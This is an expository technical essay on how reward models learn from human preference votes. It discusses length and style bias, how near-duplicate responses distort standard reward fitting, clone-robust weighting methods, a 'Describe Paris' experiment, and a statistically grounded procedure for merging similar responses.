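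The gaps in the table are modest compared with those for reward models in *RM-Bench*, but large enough to matter. With a gap of 0.12, at least 6 per cent of annotators would separate the two versions, and a Condorcet winner is certain to remain the winner when one version is added only if it beats the other by more than 56 votes to 44. Many more than 6 per cent might separate the versions, because voters who prefer short answers offset those who prefer long ones in the average.

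Arena votes give some indication of how often people are indifferent. In 159 (12 per cent) of the 1,291 accepted votes in the first round of RSI Arena, people called a tie, and in another 129 (10 per cent) they judged both answers bad. These answers came from different models, so people would probably call more ties between two paraphrases of one answer, but these votes don't show how many more.

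### Noise or preference

If annotators prefer the wordy risotto recipe, a developer can treat this as noise to remove or as a preference to respect. Halpern and colleagues lean towards treating it as noise. They write that annotators may have minor, idiosyncratic preferences among near-duplicates, but that these are usually not what a reward model should learn.

That is plausible for two paraphrases of similar length and layout, but idiosyncratic preferences would largely cancel across many annotators and leave a margin gap near zero. The preference for longer answers appears in all three arenas, so it isn't idiosyncratic. It may still be a shared bias, which averaging over more annotators would not remove.

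The evidence for a bias is strongest where answers are right or wrong. In the hard comparisons of *RM-Bench*, the Skywork model chose the correct response only 28 per cent of the time in mathematics and 31 per cent in code. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji proposed rating accuracy and other qualities separately. This improved language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. A reward model can also acquire a bias that few people share. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1 per cent of the training data towards a format is enough to bias the model significantly.

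In open-ended conversation, there is more reason to respect people's preference for longer answers. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that adjusting for length may remove information about quality, because a longer answer may be more complete. Their full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but the new ranking agreed no better with external tests of ability. In RSI Arena, one model's typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens between rounds, and the model went from 207 rating points below a common reference model to 35 below. Those ratings already adjust for length, which suggests that the extra text contained something people wanted, although the additional training may also have improved the answers in other ways.

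Features of style also seem to differ in how they relate to winning. In the French data, a varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than length or bold type was, and readers can notice vocabulary only by reading the response. This association was about as strong in conversations with several turns as in single exchanges, but the association for bold type was much weaker in the longer conversations. We would expect this if bold type mainly catches the eye, but people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the longer conversations may differ from the single exchanges in other ways.

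For a sum or a factual question, a developer therefore has good reason to stop style from affecting which answer wins. For a wedding speech, the wording is most of what the user asked for. Advice falls in between: an experienced cook may find the terse risotto recipe adequate, but a beginner needs to know how hot the stock should be, so the two versions are not equally useful to her even if a judge would say they give the same answer.

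LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the style adjustment to emoji and emotional tone. It is hard to separate style from substance here, because a cheerful tone is irrelevant to a proof but matters in a message of condolence.

Composition consistency prevents the wording of the risotto recipe from affecting the chicken recipe's result only if the two risotto recipes are exact clones. Merging them before the vote doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on which wording the developer keeps. On the ballot with ten annotators, the wordy risotto recipe beats chicken by six votes to four, but the terse one ties with it.

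## Merging or down-weighting similar responses: theorems and a training experiment

A developer who merges similar responses before the vote has to choose which wording to keep, and needs many comparisons to gather evidence about each group of responses. The developer can instead keep every wording and give less weight to those with close neighbours. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighting stabilises reward learning, provided that the distance between two texts limits how differently people value them.

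### Why an exact copy changes the learned rewards

Procaccia and colleagues want reward learning to have a property they call *robustness to approximate clones*. For any ballot and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance d such that adding a response within d of an existing one changes no existing response's learned reward by more than δ, and gives the new response a reward within δ of its neighbour's. The definition assumes that the comparison data match the population's true preferences. When data are scarce, comparisons involving a near-copy should change the rewards because they add information.

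Standard reward fitting fails this test even at distance zero. In their example, 40 per cent of annotators rank the responses a, b, c, 30 per cent rank them c, a, b, and 30 per cent rank them b, c, a. Annotators choose somewhat randomly, and when two responses are adjacent in their ranking, they pick the higher one about 91 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each response to each of the others, with one half for a response against itself.

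| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

These totals are Borda scores, and the standard fit orders responses by them. Adding a copy of c raises each response's total by its share against c. Response b gains 0.64 and a only 0.45, so b overtakes a, while c stays last. Someone who wanted b to win would therefore submit copies of c, the response that b beats most easily. The copy is at distance zero from c, yet adding it reverses the order of the rewards of a and b, so no choice of d can satisfy the definition.

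### Weighting each response by the space around it

The remedy is a *weighted fit*. A developer first chooses a space of possible responses, represented by their feature vectors. The weight w(x) of a response is the share of this space that lies closer to x than to any other response on the ballot. Let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The weighted fit chooses the rewards r that minimise

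−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x, y) ln σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs and λ > 0 sets a penalty on large rewards. At the minimum, every response x satisfies

λ r(x) = Σ w(y) [P(x, y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))],

where the sum is over all y. The right-hand side is the weighted average of x's actual win rates minus the average that the fitted rewards imply. Procaccia and colleagues show that the fit therefore orders responses by their weighted win rates. A low weight makes a response count for less as a rival but does not lower its own reward. In the example above, if a and b each have weight 1/3 and the two copies of c share the remaining third, the weighted win rates are 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, so a wins again.

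They illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a unit square. The corner (1, 0) is nearest to a quarter of the square, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are each nearest to 0.375 of it. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) raises the pair's total weight to 0.420 and lowers the weight of (0, 0) to 0.340 and that of (1, 0) to 0.240.

The pair does not divide its weight evenly. The new response gets 0.395 and the original only 0.025, because the original is now nearest only to a thin strip along the edge. The division becomes more lopsided as the copy approaches the corner:

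| Distance of the copy from (1, 1) | Pair's total | Copy | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 0.375 | – | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.0025 |
| 0 (exact copy) | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The pair's total weight approaches its original value smoothly, as the other responses require. But the original response's weight falls towards zero, then jumps to 0.1875 when the copy becomes exact. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) criticises the method for this jump and for giving neighbouring points very different weights.

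If the two responses really are interchangeable, the uneven division does little harm with unlimited data but wastes comparisons when data is limited. If both responses have the same number of comparisons, an even split averages the noise of two responses, whereas the split at distance 0.1 is only as informative as 1.13 equally weighted responses. The harm is greater if the distance is misleading. A careless or hostile contributor could add a text that differs slightly from a good answer and take nearly all of the answer's weight.

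Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose weights that avoid this, originally for benchmarks that contain several similar tasks. They fix a radius r and give one vote to every point within r of at least one response. Each point's vote is divided equally among all the responses within r of it, and a response's weight is its share of the total vote. Suppose two responses lie on a line at 0 and 10, with r = 1. Each gets half the weight. If we add a third response at 0.1, the responses at 0 and 0.1 get 0.256 each and the one at 10 gets 0.488. As the gap between the close pair shrinks to zero, the weights approach 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the same as for an exact copy. In ordinary Euclidean space, a sufficiently close copy has almost no effect on the weight of any response at least 2r away. According to Berriaud and Wattenhofer, no weight on a list of m responses can fall below 1/m². Exact calculation is probably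 too slow for long lists, so they estimate the weights by drawing random points. The number of points needed does not depend on the dimension.

Each method needs one choice besides a distance. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method needs a radius, which is hard to set for text embeddings. In a space of 1,500 dimensions, two responses a tenth of a radius apart share only about 5 per cent of their voters, so the method would treat them as almost unrelated. The weighted fit needs a space of possible responses. It treats an odd answer alone in a large empty region of that space as a frequent rival, however rarely the model produces it.

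### How close a near-copy has to be

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if annotators' rewards change with distance at a rate of at most K, as assumed earlier. Their proof sets the distance d to c · δ², where δ is the tolerance and c depends on the ballot. To make the tolerance ten times smaller, a developer would need a copy a hundred times closer.

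The argument changes the problem in three steps. It first adjusts the weights, then adds x′ with the same win rates as x, and finally replaces those win rates with the true ones for x′. The second step leaves all rewards unchanged, and the other two each change the function being minimised by an amount proportional to d. Because the function curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola, its lowest point moves by at most a constant times √d, which is why δ is squared.

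The last step has a gap because it divides by the smallest weight on the original ballot, while the function uses the weights on the enlarged ballot. The smallest weight on the enlarged ballot can shrink in proportion to d, as the corner of the square shows, and the bound then doesn't shrink with d.

The theorem still holds, and the equation for λr(x) gives a simpler proof. Let x′ be at distance d from x. By the bound derived earlier, their win rates against any rival differ by at most Kd/4. We subtract the equation for x′ from the equation for x. If r(x) is larger than r(x′), the fitted win rates of x are also larger, and they enter with a minus sign, so they can only reduce the difference. Therefore

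|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ Kd/(4λ),

whatever the weights are.

For the other rewards, consider the response whose reward rises most when x′ joins. Its lead over every rival has grown or stayed the same, so its fitted win rates have not fallen, and the rise must come from the change in weights. Moving weight from x to x′ has an effect proportional to d, because the two have nearly the same win rates and rewards. If x′ takes a total weight u from the other responses, this adds at most 2u/λ to the rise. The same argument limits the largest fall. For a given ballot, u is also at most proportional to d, so a distance proportional to δ is enough, without the square.

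The bound on |r(x) − r(x′)| doesn't depend on the weights, so standard fitting also gives near-copies nearly equal rewards. But it doesn't keep the other rewards stable.

A small δ also does not guarantee that the trained language model will change little. Halpern and colleagues warn that later training can magnify small errors in the rewards. Under the usual penalty, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to its reference probability times e^(βr), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If each reward changes by at most δ, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of up to e^(2βδ). With β = 10 and δ = 0.05, this factor is about 2.7.

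The theorem also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently, while real reward models calculate all rewards with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe how sharing parameters can break a related guarantee. When rewards are set independently, a response that every annotator prefers to another always gets the higher reward, but a reward model that is linear in fixed features can give it the lower one. Robustness to near-copies may not carry over to neural networks either, so it needs testing.

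### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on the request "Describe Paris". They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. The same model played the annotators. Its instructions described a visitor who really likes one of the topics, is mildly interested in another and is very uninterested in the third:

| Share of annotators | Really likes | Mildly interested | Very uninterested |
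|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons, each between two new descriptions on randomly drawn topics. A second dataset of the same size added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so about half of the descriptions were about eating. The annotators' instructions stayed the same. The researchers turned each description into an embedding and trained small neural networks to predict rewards, averaging the results over 20 runs.

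Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset, but art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted fit, the average rewards of the three topics changed little. When Procaccia and colleagues repeated the weighted fit with a narrower space of possible responses, romance came first in both datasets.

The reversal is what the design predicts, because the annotators have the same cyclic preferences as in the example with a, b and c. If they always follow their instructions and treat restaurants as food, the average win rates are:

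| Topic | Three topics | With restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| Art | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Food | 0.467 | 0.475 |

Art gains because 70 per cent of annotators prefer it to food, while only 40 per cent prefer romance to food. The experiment therefore shows that the predicted effect also occurs with real text and neural networks, but not how often it would arise by itself. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this and add that ordinary answers to this prompt might not fall into such distinct categories.

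They say that the datasets are too large for chance alone to explain the difference. Based on these predicted win rates, romance's lead over art should change by 0.083 between the datasets, with a standard error of about 0.039. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but one pair of datasets is modest evidence. The experiment used only one prompt and no human annotators, and the same model wrote and judged the descriptions.

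The weights in the experiment are harder to interpret than those in the square. The main version used a unit cube in 1,500 dimensions as the space of possible responses. A random point in that cube is typically about 22 units from the origin, whereas OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so nearly all of the cube is far from any actual description. The researchers also rotated the embeddings separately for each dataset, so the cube did not cover the same texts in both. They estimated the weights from 100,000 random points, or about 50 for each of the roughly 2,000 descriptions. The rewards were still stable, which is encouraging, but a developer could not assume they would be stable for another prompt.

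### The two errors in merging

Merging replaces a group of responses with a single entry. A *false merge* combines responses that some annotators value differently. Suppose two risotto recipes are identical except that one uses chicken stock and the other uses vegetable stock. Of 100 annotators, 80 eat meat and don't care about the stock, and 48 of those 80 prefer either risotto to a lentil curry. The other 20 are vegetarians. They all prefer the curry to the risotto with chicken stock, but 12 of them prefer the risotto with vegetable stock to the curry.

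The vegetable-stock version therefore beats the curry by 60 votes to 40, while the chicken-stock version loses by 52 to 48. If we pool the comparisons, the merged risotto entry beats the curry with 54 per cent of the votes. But if the model then answers with the chicken-stock recipe, a majority of annotators would prefer the curry. They can't express that preference on the merged ballot because it doesn't distinguish between the stocks.

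A *missed merge* leaves two near-clones among the candidates, and how much this matters depends on the voting rule. Under standard reward fitting, even an exact copy can change the winner, so a missed merge can do as much harm as a false one. Exact clones do not affect a maximal lottery, and near-clones barely affect how well it does against the other responses. A developer who uses maximal lotteries therefore has less reason to merge and can merge only the clearest cases.

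Pooling the data of merged responses also does not make the rewards fully robust. Suppose two wordings in a group beat the chicken recipe 60 and 50 per cent of the time, so their pooled win rate is 55 per cent. Adding an exact copy of the stronger wording raises the average to 56.7 per cent. Even when the copy is exact, the size of this shift depends on how different the group's members are. Procaccia and colleagues note that pooling responses with identical features solves the problem of exact copies, but that no such preparation of the data makes the standard fit robust to approximate ones. Using only one representative's comparisons avoids the shift but discards the other members' data.

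A developer has to merge similar responses before drawing the pairs that annotators compare, or else reweight the comparisons so that each group counts once as a rival. Changing the labels is not enough. If a developer in the Paris experiment relabeled every description of restaurants as food, food would still be the rival in half of the comparisons, so art would still have a higher average win rate than romance, 0.550 against 0.500.

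### Chains of similar responses

Small differences can add up across a group. Suppose x₁, x₂, …, x_k are k versions of a recipe, and the margins of any two neighbouring versions against each response outside the group differ by at most ε. The margins of x₁ and x_k can then differ by as much as (k − 1)ε. With six versions and ε = 0.04, that is 0.20. x₁ could beat the chicken by 55 votes to 45 and x₆ could lose to it by the same score, even though the win rates of neighbouring versions differ by at most two percentage points.

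A method that joins responses through any chain of matches will put all six in one group. The merging rule should therefore limit the group's *widest gap*, the largest difference between any two members' margins against the same outside response. If a developer only checks that each member is within ε of one representative, the widest gap can be as large as 2ε.

Limiting the widest gap within a group splits some chains. With a limit of 0.10, the six versions could form two groups of three, each with a widest gap of 0.08. The third and fourth versions would then be in different groups despite being only 0.04 apart. Other splits would be equally valid, but they would also leave near-clones on the ballot. Procaccia and colleagues also suggest clustering responses into larger units so that each gets more comparisons, and acknowledge that some of these could still be approximate clones. Merging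 therefore works best with a weighted fit or a voting rule that tolerates near-clones.

### A procedure for merging

A developer could combine grouping by meaning with evidence about votes as follows:

1. Before looking at the votes, state the largest margin gap that a merged group may have.
2. Group the responses by meaning. Treat these groups only as candidates for merging, since people can vote differently on two texts with the same meaning if one is longer.
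3. Choose several responses outside each group as rivals, including the strongest ones. Ask the same annotators to compare every member of the group with each rival.
4. Estimate the group's widest gap and calculate an upper confidence limit for it.
5. Merge the group only if the upper limit is below the stated bound. Otherwise, divide the group and test the parts with new comparisons, or leave the responses separate.
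6. Ask annotators to compare the members of a merged group with one another, and keep the wording that the majority prefers.

Using the upper limit in step 5 means that merging requires evidence of similarity. If a developer merged whenever the data failed to show a difference, groups with the fewest comparisons would be the easiest to merge.

The bound in step 1 should be tighter where a mistake would do more harm. A developer could allow a wider gap for dinner suggestions than for medical advice, where a small group of annotators may have noticed a dangerous difference. For maximal lotteries, merging lowers the expected margin against the remaining responses by at most this bound.

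### How many comparisons this takes

With n independent comparisons, the standard error of a margin near zero is about 1/√n, and the standard error of the difference between two such margins is √(2/n). Suppose two wordings have the same true margin against the chicken, and we want a 95 per cent confidence interval of at most ±0.1 around the estimated difference. If different people judge each wording, we need about 770 comparisons per wording, or 1,540 in total.

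Using the same annotators for both wordings requires far fewer comparisons, because only those who rank the chicken between the two contribute to the difference. If 5 per cent of annotators do so, with half favouring each wording, about 77 people are enough, for a total of 154 comparisons. If none of 60 people ranks the chicken between the wordings, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share who would is about 5 per cent, and the upper limit on the gap is therefore about 0.1.

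The number of comparisons needed rises quickly for larger groups. Five wordings and ten rivals have 50 margins between them. Hoeffding's inequality, a conservative standard bound, requires about 6,100 independent comparisons for each margin, or about 300,000 in total, to be 95 per cent sure that no estimated gap is wrong by more than 0.1.

Ordinary preference data fall far short of this. In the Paris experiment, each description appeared in only one comparison, which Procaccia and colleagues say is closer to practice than the many comparisons per pair that their theorem assumes. One comparison gives an estimated margin of 1 or −1, which is useless for measuring a gap. Pooling responses by meaning produces enough data to estimate the group's margin, but it hides the differences within the group that would reveal a false merge.

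Near-copies can also make results less reliable when the data are sampled. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests algorithms that rank AI agents from samples of evaluation tasks. Ranking errors generally increased when the experiment added a clone of each of the eight agents, placed directly above or below its original on every task. Part of the increase may come from having 16 agents to rank instead of eight, and two nearly equal agents are easy to put in the wrong order. But a developer who must order two paraphrases from a few comparisons would face the same difficulty.

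Testing the grouping method is cheaper than testing every group. A developer could draw 300 matched pairs from many prompts, choose a random rival for each, and ask one annotator per pair to compare both wordings with that rival. If 15 of the 300 annotators rank the rival between the wordings, the estimated rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 2.5 to 7.5 per cent. The average margin gap against such rivals is then probably below 0.15. Because this figure is an average, a few serious false merges, such as the two kinds of stock, could still go undetected.
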